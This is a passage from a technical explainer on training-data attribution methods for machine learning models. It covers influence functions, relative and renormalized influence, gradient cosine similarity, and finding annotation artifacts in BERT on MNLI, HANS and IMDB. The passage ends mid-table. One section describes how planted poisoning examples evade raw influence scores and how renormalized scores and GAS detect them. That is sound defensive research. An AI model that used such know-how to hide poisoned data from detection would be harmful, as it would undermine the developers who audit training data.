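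An outlier's update can be long even if its gradient is not. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021), a guide to influence functions for physicists, points out that the gradients of unrepresentative examples may lie in directions where the loss hardly curves. The inverse Hessian stretches gradients most in these directions.

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd prove part of the link between an example's loss and the length of its gradient. For a model with a single output and a common loss, such as the logistic or squared loss, an example with a lower loss always has a smaller derivative of the loss with respect to that output. The full gradient also depends on how strongly the output responds to each parameter, so the link is not exact, but in their experiments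 loss and gradient length rose and fell together.

The hinge loss of a support vector machine is an exception, because it has the same slope for every training example that violates the margin. Barshan and colleagues show that the raw score therefore ranks these examples by their similarity to the test input and gives no extra weight to those the model fits worst.

### Limiting how much the model may change

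The raw score compares training examples after the same change in weight. Barshan and colleagues compare them after the same change in the model. They look for the training example that can change the test loss most if reweighting it may move the parameters by at most a small distance δ. The solution takes four steps:

1. Changing the weight of example i by ε moves the parameters by −ε · H⁻¹g_i and changes the test loss by −ε · g_testᵀH⁻¹g_i.
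2. The parameters may move by at most δ, so the size of ε can be at most δ / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖, where the double bars stand for the length of a vector.
3. The change in test loss is proportional to ε, so it is largest at this limit, where its size is δ · |g_testᵀH⁻¹g_i| / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖.
4. Since δ is the same for every training example, it does not affect the ranking and drops out.

Keeping the sign, so that helpful and harmful examples stay apart, gives the θ-relative influence:

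**g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖**

An outlier with a long update reaches the limit after a small change in weight, so it gets less credit for its size.

A drawback of limiting parameter distance is that the θ-relative scores will generally differ between two networks that compute exactly the same function with differently scaled parameters. Barshan and colleagues' other version limits the change in the model's outputs instead. It averages the squared change in loss over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities, and requires this average to be at most δ². They show that this is equivalent to limiting the difference between the model's probability distributions before and after reweighting, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

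For this version they replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix F, which is the average of g gᵀ over the same inputs and labels. F and H are close if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, and Barshan and colleagues found that they returned similar examples. Reweighting example i by ε changes the loss on an example with gradient g by −ε · gᵀF⁻¹g_i. Squaring this and averaging gives

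**ε² · g_iᵀ F⁻¹ F F⁻¹ g_i = ε² · g_iᵀ F⁻¹ g_i**

The right-hand side is ε² times the self-influence of example i. The largest permitted change in weight is therefore δ divided by the square root of the self-influence. Writing H for F again, the ℓ-relative influence is

**g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i / √(g_iᵀ H⁻¹ g_i)**

### Angles instead of lengths

θ-relative influence divides the raw score by the length of the update, which leaves the length of the test gradient times the cosine of the angle between the update and that gradient. The test gradient's length is fixed for a given test input, so the score ranks training examples by angle alone. An example scores highest if its update points in the same direction as the test gradient.

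The ℓ-relative score also ranks by a cosine, but it first multiplies both gradients by H⁻¹ᐟ², the square root of the inverse Hessian. This stretches flat directions relative to steep ones.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the Hessian H = diag(1, 4), so the curvature is 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. An ordinary training example has the gradient (0.3, 0.05), and an outlier has the gradient (1, 3). Multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives an update of (0.3, 0.0125) for the ordinary example and (1, 0.75) for the outlier. The updates have lengths of 0.30 and 1.25, respectively. The self-influence is 0.0906 for the ordinary example and 3.25 for the outlier.

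| Score | Test gradient (1, 0): ordinary | Test gradient (1, 0): outlier | Test gradient (0, 1): ordinary | Test gradient (0, 1): outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw influence | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.0125 | 0.75 |
| θ-relative | 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| ℓ-relative | 0.997 | 0.555 | 0.042 | 0.416 |

For the test gradient (1, 0), the outlier has more than three times the raw score of the ordinary example. But much of the outlier's update is in the second direction, which does not affect this test input, while almost all of the ordinary example's update is in the first. Both relative scores therefore rank the ordinary example higher.

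For the test gradient (0, 1), all three scores rank the outlier first. The ordinary example hardly moves the second parameter, so the outlier is more relevant. Relative influence removes the advantage of a large update, but an outlier can still rank first if its update points in the right direction.

The example also shows how the same outlier ranks first in many lists. For a test gradient of length 1, the ordinary example's raw score is at most 0.30. The outlier's raw score is above 0.30 for every such gradient within about 76 degrees of the outlier's update.

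### Gradient cosine similarity and z-normalized scores

Gradient cosine similarity is a simpler score that leaves out the Hessian and uses the angle between the two gradients themselves:

**g_test · g_i / (‖g_test‖ · ‖g_i‖)**

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) takes gradient cosine similarity from earlier work by Charpiat and colleagues and shows how it relates to relative influence. Very strong damping makes the inverse Hessian close to a constant multiple of the identity. The constant cancels in the θ-relative score and leaves g_test · g_i / ‖g_i‖, which ranks training examples in the same order as gradient cosine similarity.

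In the worked example, where the test gradient is (1, 0), gradient cosine similarity gives the same order as relative influence, with 0.986 for the ordinary example and 0.316 for the outlier. With the same Hessian but other gradients, the orders can differ. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 1), training example A has the gradient (1, 1), and training example B has the gradient (1, 4). Gradient cosine similarity ranks A first, with 1 against 0.86 for B. The steep second direction shrinks A's update to (1, 0.25) and B's to (1, 1), which is exactly in line with the test gradient. B therefore has the higher θ-relative score, 1.41 against 1.21.

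The ℓ-relative score again ranks A first, with 1.12 against 0.89. It transforms both gradients in the same way, so a training example whose gradient is parallel to the test gradient always gets the highest possible score. Barshan and colleagues nevertheless found that the two relative scores returned visually similar digits.

Bacha and George prefer gradient cosine similarity because it requires no inverse Hessian and, in their view, gives more coherent explanations. For one test photograph, they compare the top ten training images under this measure with the top ten under ordinary influence functions. The images selected by gradient cosine similarity look like the test photograph, while many of those selected by influence functions are atypical. This is weak evidence that the Hessian is unnecessary, because the comparison was made by eye on a single photograph. A later section covers more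 systematic tests of such measures.

Han and colleagues use z-normalization to standardize the scores for each test input. Unlike these methods, z-normalization leaves the order of the training examples unchanged, so an outlier that ranked first still ranks first.

Influence scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each training example and a column for each test input. Z-normalization rescales each column, while relative influence rescales each row. Rescaling columns is useful for comparing or adding scores across test inputs, because otherwise a test input with a long gradient would count for more. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) standardizes the scores for each validation example before choosing training data for a language model. *Steering by Influence* standardizes the scores for each layer of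 a network so that layers with large scores do not dominate. The standardization itself does not correct for long training gradients in either case.

### How relative influence performed

Barshan and colleagues repeated the count of top examples on a convolutional network that classified 73 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Across 10,000 test images, only 2,279 different training images ranked first under the raw score, compared with 8,264 under the θ-relative score and 8,336 under the ℓ-relative score. The average probability that the model gave to the labels of these top-ranked images was 43 percent under the raw score, 92 percent under the θ-relative score and 93 percent under the ℓ-relative score.

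The relative scores avoid outliers and select different training images for different test images, but a random choice would too. Drawing one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random for each test image would give about 9,060 different images, and the network would fit many of them well. We can't tell from the counts whether the images selected by the scores had anything to do with the predictions.

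A removal test on the MNIST model addresses this more directly. Barshan and colleagues picked 100 test images at random and found the most helpful training image for each under every score. They removed that image, retrained with the same random seed and measured the changes. For comparison, they also removed each test image's nearest neighbour by pixel distance. The table gives the averages, with standard errors for the test loss.

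| Top image chosen by | Change in test loss | Change in parameters | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw influence | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| θ-relative | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-relative | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes over the training set. Removing the top θ-relative image changed the test loss about four fifths as much as removing the top raw image, and changed the parameters about a tenth as much. The raw score also worked as intended on this model, ranking outliers first because they had the largest average effect.

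The standard errors are large, however. With 100 test images, a standard error of 0.0027 means the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.027, three times their average. A few test images with large changes probably account for much of the result.

Barshan and colleagues also divided the change in test loss by the change in parameters for each test image and averaged these ratios. The average was 0.31 for the raw score and 0.46 for the θ-relative score, with standard errors of 0.17 and 0.23. The θ-relative score is meant to maximize this ratio, so its advantage for a typical test image may be much smaller than the averages in the table suggest.

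### Russian surnames and a red truck

The clearest example uses the LSTM network that classifies surnames by language, with scores from its last layer. The network correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The raw score ranked Tokovoi, Nasikan, Bakai, Mihailutsa, Jugai and Mikhailutsa as the most helpful training names. All six are labelled Russian in the data, but the network misclassified them all as Japanese. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov, Tzayukov, Haryukov and Tsarakov, which all end in "kov" and were classified correctly by the network.

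The raw list may still be accurate. When the network misclassifies a Russian name as Japanese, training on that name pushes the last layer strongly towards "Russian", which may help with other Russian names whatever their spelling. But the list doesn't show a user why the network classified Vasyukov in particular as Russian. The "kov" names offer a plausible reason, although Barshan and colleagues did not test it by removing those names and retraining. A search for similar spellings would probably have found the same names.

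On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network misclassified a red truck as a car. Ranking the training images by their relative score for the label "car" returned several red cars similar in shade and shape. Barshan and colleagues take this as a sign that these cars led to the error. If so, a developer could add more red trucks to the training set, or cars in more colours. Typical examples can therefore help with debugging when each training image is fine but the collection is unbalanced.

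In another case, the network classified an image as a bird but also gave "plane" a high probability. Barshan and colleagues compared the test image with the most relevant training images for each label and concluded from the resemblance that the test image showed a plane. A person could use relative influence this way to check an uncertain prediction, though they would still have to judge the resemblance by eye.

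Relative influence and a nearest-neighbour search by pixel distance selected mostly different training images. For the CIFAR-10 network, only 2.6 to 5.6 percent of the images that relative influence ranked highest were also among the test image's nearest neighbours. The overlap was 26 to 35 percent for the logistic regression on MNIST, which works directly on pixels.

### What the division leaves out

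Unlike a raw score, a relative score does not estimate the effect of removing a training example. In the worked example with the test gradient (1, 0), removing the outlier from a training set of 1,000 should raise the test loss by 0.001, and removing the ordinary example should raise it by 0.0003, but both relative scores rank the ordinary example first. If the raw scores are accurate, this ranking is wrong for someone who wants to know which single example the prediction depended on most.

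The division can also hide the examples a developer is looking for. A mislabelled photograph that slightly affects hundreds of predictions may come first on many lists ranked by raw score but on few ranked by relative score. *Hessian-based toolbox*, the physics guide, recommends using the raw score's tendency to favour unrepresentative examples to find outliers and judge how reliable a model is.

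Barshan and colleagues do not claim that relative influence is better for every purpose, and they write that a data scientist whose data contain spurious examples may well want to see both lists. They argue that users would find the examples chosen by relative influence more intuitive and acceptable, but their evidence for this is their own impressions of the images and names. They did not test it on users and suggest a large study to do so.

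### Planted examples with a low loss

The advice to debug with raw scores depends on faulty training examples having a high loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that this assumption can fail badly when someone has planted the faults on purpose. They added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, and trained 30 networks on the combined set. These networks always classified test images of zeros as "airplane". Networks trained without the planted zeros classified such images almost at random, so the planted zeros were clearly responsible.

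The raw influence functions nevertheless ranked photographs of frogs highest. The zeros look so alike that the networks learned them easily, and their losses were often several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs. Each zero therefore had a tiny gradient and a low score. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. Removing a single zero would change little, because 149 others remain, but a developer looking for the cause of the error needs to find the whole group.

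Their remedy, renormalized influence, divides by the length of the training gradient instead of the length of the update:

**g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i / ‖g_i‖**

After this change, the top five images were consistently zeros. Unlike gradient cosine similarity, the score keeps the Hessian, but it doesn't cancel the stretching of flat directions, which θ-relative influence does. In the worked example with the test gradient (1, 0), the ordinary example scores 0.986 and the outlier scores 0.316. The score also takes less computation than relative influence because it requires no additional products with the inverse Hessian. In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd call the need to compute such a product for every training example the biggest limitation of relative influence.

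Hammoudeh and Lowd's best method for finding attacks, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), drops the Hessian and averages gradient cosine similarity over copies of the model saved during training. The saved copies matter because planted examples may have a high loss early on, before the model has learned them. In one test, an attacker added 50 sentences to a data set of 67,349 movie-review sentences to change a particular prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd rated each method by how high it ranked the planted sentences, with 1 as a perfect score. Ordinary influence functions scored 0.005, adding up plain gradient products over the saved copies scored 0.32, and GAS scored 0.996.

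Long gradients in a few layers can cause a similar problem within a single example. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's networks, the first and last layers held 0.04 percent of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the attacked image's gradient. They therefore also tried dividing each layer's part of the gradient by its own length, which keeps those two layers from dominating the score.

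### When normalizing finds the more influential examples

In theory, dividing by length should select training images that have less effect on the test input. Hammoudeh and Lowd found no such reduction on ordinary photographs. They chose test images that retrained networks got wrong 10 to 20 percent of the time, removed the training images that each method ranked highest, and trained 20 new networks. At every removal fraction they tried, removing the images with the highest renormalized scores caused at least as many errors on the test image, on average, as removing those with the highest raw scores. They removed groups of images, so their result does not contradict the MNIST test, in which Barshan and colleagues removed one image at a time.

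Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, obtained a larger improvement on a language model with 8 billion parameters. They searched its 365 million training passages for those that most influenced its answers to 5,415 prompts about facts, such as which country a college is in. To test a passage, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

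The ten passages with the highest plain gradient products raised that probability by an average of 0.04 percent. Dividing the gradients by their norms brought the increase to 1.95 percent. Without this division, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages, whose gradients add up over many words. TrackStar, the full method, also corrects for curvature and reached 2.11 percent. Its scores amount to ℓ-relative influence with an approximate Hessian.

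Chang and colleagues note that this is surprising, because their test does not penalize a passage for changing the rest of the model. They conclude that the division removes noise from the estimates. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) gives evidence for the same explanation. In a logistic regression on MNIST, the error in the estimated parameter change grew linearly with the length of the training gradient. In language models, examples containing words with large gradients always ranked highest, yet retraining without them sometimes changed the parameters very little or not at all. The paper's adjusted influence functions give such examples less weight.

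The case for relative scores thus depends on the model. In Barshan and colleagues' logistic regression, the raw scores correctly identified outliers with a large effect, and dividing by length selected examples that had less effect but were more specific. In large networks, a long gradient may be a sign that the estimate is wrong, and dividing by length can then improve both the explanation and its accuracy.

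*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) suggests that some researchers may have judged influence functions useless because they did not normalize the gradients. It gives a modest example, in which normalizing put 5s in a similar style in the top three places for a handwritten 5.

### Normalized scores in recent work

Most recent studies of language models use some form of normalization. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) divides by self-influence because a text's gradient sums the gradients of all its words, so a few badly predicted words can dominate it. *Influcoder* (2026) uses gradient cosine similarity, partly to avoid favouring examples with long gradients and partly because estimates of the inverse Hessian can be unstable. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares raw gradients, gradients scaled to length 1, and gradients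 adjusted the way Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts its steps.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested ℓ-relative influence by retraining. They trained five language models, each with about 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it and ranked the rest by their influence on the models' preference for grammatical sentences. They then removed the top 60,000 and retrained the models from scratch.

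Removing the sentences selected by the ranking lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. This held for every phenomenon and all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. The ranking clearly found sentences that mattered, but Dai and colleagues did not compare it with a ranking by raw scores, so the experiment does not show how much the normalization contributed.

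Normalized scores can still return examples that lack the property a researcher wants. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models, one with and one without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They then checked whether three kinds of normalized score returned those sentences. The top examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain the construction or fact itself.

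*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) presents a method with a similar name to relative influence, but it corrects a different error. Influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, even in logistic regression. Rescaling is meant to predict this effect more accurately, whereas relative influence deliberately ranks examples by something else. An outlier that has a large effect should therefore keep a high rescaled score.

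## Explaining text classifications and finding annotation artifacts

Han and colleagues applied influence functions to BERT in 2020, using the ordinary score rather than a relative one. They compared the influential training examples with saliency maps, a widely used way of explaining a text classifier's predictions. They also used the scores to look for annotation artifacts, which are patterns that come from how people wrote or labelled the data and that let a model guess the label without doing the task. For example, if people often write contradictory sentences by adding "not", a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears.

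### Sentiment, inference and HANS

Han and colleagues chose one task in which single words often decide the label and one in which they rarely do. The first was sentiment analysis on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. They trained BERT on 10,000 of these sentences, reached 89.6 percent accuracy on 872 held-out ones, and explained the predictions for 50.

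The other task was natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Han and colleagues used MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs from ten genres, each labeled entailment, neutral or contradiction. They merged the last two labels into "non-entailment".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had already suspected that models trained on MNLI take a shortcut and predict entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise is called lexical overlap. They counted 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation but the hypothesis does not, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation. A random sample of 10,000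 pairs, like the one Han and colleagues trained on, would contain about 55 supporting pairs and 7 contradicting ones.

To test models for the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a diagnostic set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. Every hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

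McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, and tested them on HANS. All four almost always answered "entailment". On the pairs where that answer was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object had swapped places. Crowd workers got 76 percent of a HANS sample right and did about equally well on both labels, so their mistakes probably had different causes from the models' mistakes. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, most of the models' failures disappeared, which suggests that the original training data were largely responsible.

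HANS results show how a model behaves in general. Han and colleagues wanted to know whether the model relied on lexical overlap for a particular sentence pair. They used 30 pairs from HANS, covering all its templates, and 50 ordinary pairs from MNLI.

### What a saliency map can show about a sentence pair

A neural network represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. The saliency score that Han and colleagues used is

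**−(∂L/∂e) · e**

where e is the word's embedding and L is the loss for the label that the model predicted. The score estimates how much this loss would rise if one shrank the embedding to zero. A positive score therefore means that the word supports the prediction, and a negative score means that it counts against it. Han and colleagues then scale the scores so that their absolute values add up to 1 for each input.

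In a film review, a word like "dull" may settle the label by itself, so highlighting it is a reasonable explanation. The label of an NLI pair, however, depends on how the words of one sentence relate to those of the other. If a saliency map highlights "lawyer" in the pair about the doctors, the reader can't tell whether the model compared who visited whom or only detected the repeated word. For this reason, Han and colleagues expected saliency maps to explain sentiment better than inference.

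### Comparing influential examples with salient words

Saliency maps score words in the test input and influence functions score training examples, so Han and colleagues needed a way to compare the two. For each test input, they picked the words with the most positive, most negative and median saliency scores. For each word, they collected the training examples that contained it and had the label the model predicted for the test input. They then averaged the influence scores of the top 10, 20 and 50 percent of these examples, and of all of them.

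In sentiment analysis, Han and colleagues found that the training examples with the highest average influence on a prediction were generally those containing the word that most supported it. For example, if a negative prediction depended on "dull", training sentences containing "dull" would support it most. They found the opposite pattern for natural language inference (NLI).

In their second comparison, they deleted one of the three words from the test input, recomputed all the influence scores and counted how many of the top training examples stayed in the top group. The table gives the average share that stayed among the top 10 and the top 100 of the 10,000 training examples.

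| Deleted word | Sentiment, top 10 | Sentiment, top 100 | NLI, top 10 | NLI, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Median | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most negative | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Han and colleagues expected that deleting the most positive word would change the list most, because it removes the main support for the prediction. This happened in sentiment analysis, but in NLI, deleting the most negative word changed the list most, leaving only about three of the top ten examples in place. Han and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation agree on sentiment but can differ greatly on NLI.

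The disagreement alone does not show which of the two is right. A gradient describes the effect of a small change in an embedding, but deleting a word is a large change that can make an NLI pair ungrammatical or alter its true label. Influence scores for BERT are also approximations that rest on assumptions BERT violates. Han and colleagues supported these scores by removing training examples and retraining the model, as a later section describes, but they ran no similar check on the saliency maps.

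Changed predictions could also account for some of the lost overlap. With two labels, the loss gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions. If deleting a word flips the prediction and the scores are then computed for the new label, the ranking reverses and almost none of the original top ten examples remain in the top ten. A few such flips would lower the average considerably. The table is therefore better evidence that both methods respond to the most positive word in sentiment analysis than that they disagree about how the model handles NLI.

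### The manager and the secretary

Han and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pair from HANS. The premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly predicted entailment. A person would explain this by pointing out that the premise is in the passive voice, so the secretary did the encouraging.

None of the training pairs with the highest and lowest scores had anything to do with managers or secretaries. Four pairs supported the prediction most, and all carried the label entailment:

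- The premise and the hypothesis are both "Because you're having fun."
- A sentence about a visit by Lillian Carter, the president's mother, comes with the hypothesis "The president's mother visited."
- "Inverse price caps" comes with "Inward caps on price."
- "Do it now, think 'bout it later" comes with "Don't think about it now, just do it."

The two pairs that most opposed the prediction were labeled non-entailment. In one, the hypothesis adds "the case" to a remark by someone called John. In the other, the premise describes initiatives to raise public awareness about personal finance, and the hypothesis is that personal finance is itself such an initiative.

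In all six pairs, the hypothesis repeats many words of the premise. The last supporting pair and the last opposing pair also reverse the order of phrases, as the test input does. Han and colleagues conclude that the model might be relying on word overlap rather than on the relation between active and passive voice. Because the prediction is correct, neither the predicted label nor the model's accuracy would have revealed this.

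The example makes the shortcut easy to see and fits the failures that McCoy and colleagues found. However, BERT had learned a good deal of grammar from other text before Han and colleagues trained it on MNLI, and their influence scores cover only the MNLI pairs. BERT could have learned about the passive voice in that earlier training and used MNLI training only to connect it with the label, and the influential MNLI pairs might look much the same either way. A reader also has to spot the pattern by eye in six sentence pairs, and people easily find patterns in small samples.

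### Fitting a curve to overlap and influence

To replace this judgment by eye with a number, Han and colleagues developed a test that uses all 10,000 training pairs. They reason that if the model relies on an artifact for a particular input, the most influential training examples should contain that artifact. For lexical overlap, the test works as follows:

1. Compute the influence score of every training pair on the test input, for the label that the model predicted.
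2. Standardize the scores, and call the result z.
3. Compute the lexical overlap of every training pair.
4. Fit the curve **overlap = a + b·z + c·z²** to the 10,000 points.
5. Read off the coefficient c.

Han and colleagues chose the squared term, which makes the curve symmetrical apart from its tilt, because an artifact should be common at both ends of the ranking. When a prediction depends on overlap, a high-overlap pair labelled entailment pushes the model towards the shortcut, and one labelled non-entailment pushes it away. If the term's coefficient, c, is positive, overlap is higher among the most supportive and most opposing pairs than among those in the middle. If c is near zero, overlap has no such relation to influence, and if c is negative, the most influential pairs have less overlap.

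The average coefficient for the HANS pairs was +3.28 × 10⁻³ when the model predicted entailment and +3.30 × 10⁻³ when it predicted non-entailment. Han and colleagues infer from this surprising similarity that the model recognized the overlap even when it predicted non-entailment. The average for the 50 ordinary MNLI pairs was +0.65 × 10⁻³, about a fifth as large.

They then examined sentence pairs with two artifacts that suggest different labels. They took the HANS pairs labeled entailment, presumably 15 of the 30, and negated each hypothesis by hand. "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor", which changed the correct label to non-entailment. For both versions, they fitted one curve for lexical overlap and another for the presence of a negation in the training pair.

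The coefficients are hard to interpret by themselves, so the last column below converts c into a difference in percentage points. This is the difference between the overlap of training pairs five standard deviations from the average, taking the mean of both ends, and the overlap of pairs at the average. Taking the mean cancels the linear term, so the difference is 25c if overlap runs from 0 to 1.

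| Test inputs | Feature of the training pairs | Coefficient c (× 10⁻³) | Difference at z = ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted entailment | Overlap | +3.28 | +8.2 |
| HANS, predicted non-entailment | Overlap | +3.30 | +8.3 |
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | Overlap | +0.65 | +1.6 |
| HANS entailments, original | Overlap | +3.05 | +7.6 |
| HANS entailments, negated | Overlap | +0.53 | +1.3 |
| HANS entailments, original | Negation | −1.13 | −2.8 |
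| HANS entailments, negated | Negation | +0.27 | +0.7 |

An extra 8 percentage points of overlap is less than one more shared word in a ten-word hypothesis. For ordinary MNLI pairs, the difference is about a sixth of a word. The gap grows with the square of the distance, so at ten standard deviations it would be four times as large, or about 33 points for HANS. The pattern is therefore clear only for the few training pairs with extreme scores.

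### Does the pattern show that the model used the artifact?

Han and colleagues write that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it. One reason is that influential training examples often resemble the test input in many ways at once. HANS hypotheses are short and simple, and training pairs that are short and simple may have unusually high overlap. The model could then be responding to sentence length or style, and the coefficient for overlap would still be positive. Han and colleagues tested only overlap and negation, so the coefficients do not rule this out.

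High-loss training examples could also produce part of the pattern. A model that has learned the shortcut fits high-overlap training pairs labeled non-entailment badly, so these pairs tend to get extreme scores for every test input, whether or not the model's prediction for that input depends on overlap. Han and colleagues did not correct for this effect, though relative influence would have.

If this were the whole explanation, the coefficient should be similar for all test inputs, but it was five times as large for HANS as for ordinary MNLI pairs. Even if high-loss examples produced the entire MNLI value, they would account for only about a fifth of the HANS value. The sign change for negation is further evidence that the pattern depends on the test input.

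The comparison between HANS and MNLI also has a weakness, because c depends on how far the extreme scores lie from the average. Suppose that, for each of two test inputs, the most influential 1 percent of training pairs have 20 points more overlap than the rest. If their scores lie five standard deviations from the average for one input and nine for the other, c will be about three times as large for the first, although the overlap is the same. Comparing the average overlap of the top 100 pairs with that of the other pairs would avoid this problem.

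The negation experiment also changes both negation and word overlap. Adding "did not" introduces words that the premise lacks and changes "saw" to "see", so only four of the seven words in "The lawyers did not see the professor" occur in the premise, where previously all did. Han and colleagues take the lower overlap coefficient as a sign that the two artifacts compete, but it may have dropped simply because there was less overlap. A negated hypothesis whose words all appeared in the premise would have separated these explanations.

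The condition may not even be necessary. If a model learns the same shortcut from hundreds of examples and fits them all well, each example may get a low score, like the planted zeros that Hammoudeh and Lowd studied. An artifact that the model has learned thoroughly may therefore be missing from the top of the list.

The numbers also come from 30 HANS pairs and 50 MNLI pairs, and Han and colleagues report the average coefficients without standard errors. The most practical limitation is that someone has to propose an artifact before measuring it. Han and colleagues knew from earlier work that overlap and negation were good candidates, but a developer with a new data set would have to guess at candidates by reading the influential examples.

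### Highlighting words in the training examples

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* and tried to make the guessing easier. Their method, training-feature attribution, finds the influential training examples and then highlights the words that contributed most to their influence. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the words of the training example, much as a saliency map takes the gradient of the prediction with respect to the words of the test input.

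The highlights can reveal an artifact that the test input does not contain. In an invented example, a classifier rates the tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic, and the influential training tweet is "shut up!". Someone shown the whole training tweet would probably blame the words "shut up". Highlighting the exclamation mark would show that it mattered.

To find single-word artifacts, Pezeshkpour and colleagues list the words highlighted most often across many influential examples. For more abstract artifacts, such as lexical overlap, a person has to look at the highlighted examples. In both cases, the last step is to edit some inputs and see whether the predictions change.

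Influence functions required too much computation for this, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues found training examples with two less demanding methods based on BERT's last layer: relative influence and a nearest-neighbour search by Euclidean distance. They tested the combinations on two known artifacts.

The first artifact was the numerical rating, such as "8/10", that some film reviews in the IMDB dataset mention. Changing the rating to the opposite extreme flipped the model's prediction for 38 percent of 100 test reviews, so the model was using it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues counted how often a method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10. The second artifact was lexical overlap. They tested it on HANS pairs that a model trained on 10,000 MNLI pairs had wrongly labelled entailment, and counted how often the top highlighted word in a training pair occurred in both its premise and its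 hypothesis.

| Method | Ratings found in IMDB | Shared word found for HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Saliency map, gradients | 64% | – |
| Saliency map, integrated gradients | 78% | – |
| Relative influence, no highlighting | 0% | 32.0% |
| Relative influence with gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| Relative influence with integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Nearest neighbours with gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
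| Nearest neighbours with integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |

Integrated gradients, which appear in several rows, refine the plain gradient by averaging it over a path from a blank input to the real one. A saliency map can't be scored on HANS because every word in a HANS hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so highlighting any hypothesis word would count as a success.

On IMDB, the list of training reviews was useless without highlighting, but with it the list almost always revealed the ratings. A saliency map on the test review also revealed them most of the time, which fits Han and colleagues' view that word highlighting suits sentiment analysis. On HANS, the choice of training examples mattered more than the highlighting. Adding highlights to relative influence raised the success rate only from 32 to about 40 percent, while the nearest-neighbour search did about twice as well.

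All the test inputs in these two experiments contained the artifact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on a good set of difficult examples, and call building one the biggest challenge. Collecting HANS-like examples requires already suspecting what is wrong with the model.

In two other data sets, they found artifacts that nobody had reported. One contains tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Reading whole influential tweets did not help them find artifacts, but the highlighted words included "@", "!", "you" and "is". Masking "you" changed the model's prediction for 13.6 percent of the tweets that contained it, and masking "!" did so for 7.6 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a random word. An ordinary saliency map also revealed several irrelevant words, including "you" and "@".

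The other data set was BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training examples tended to have the same form, whatever their subject. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then changed the test questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but the model reversed only 23 percent of them. This demonstrates discovery better than the HANS experiments do, because the researchers noticed the pattern in the influential examples before confirming it by editing the questions.

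### A study with nine users

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether these explanations help people find artifacts. They planted artifacts in IMDB reviews by adding adjectives such as "cinematic" or "bizarre" to positive reviews, or by changing first names or pronouns. The planted words indicated the label in the training data but not in the test data.

Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning each did three tasks, one with each kind of explanation. In each task, they saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and had to name the planted words. They could also enter their own text and see what the model predicted.

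| Explanation | Artifacts identified | Model queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
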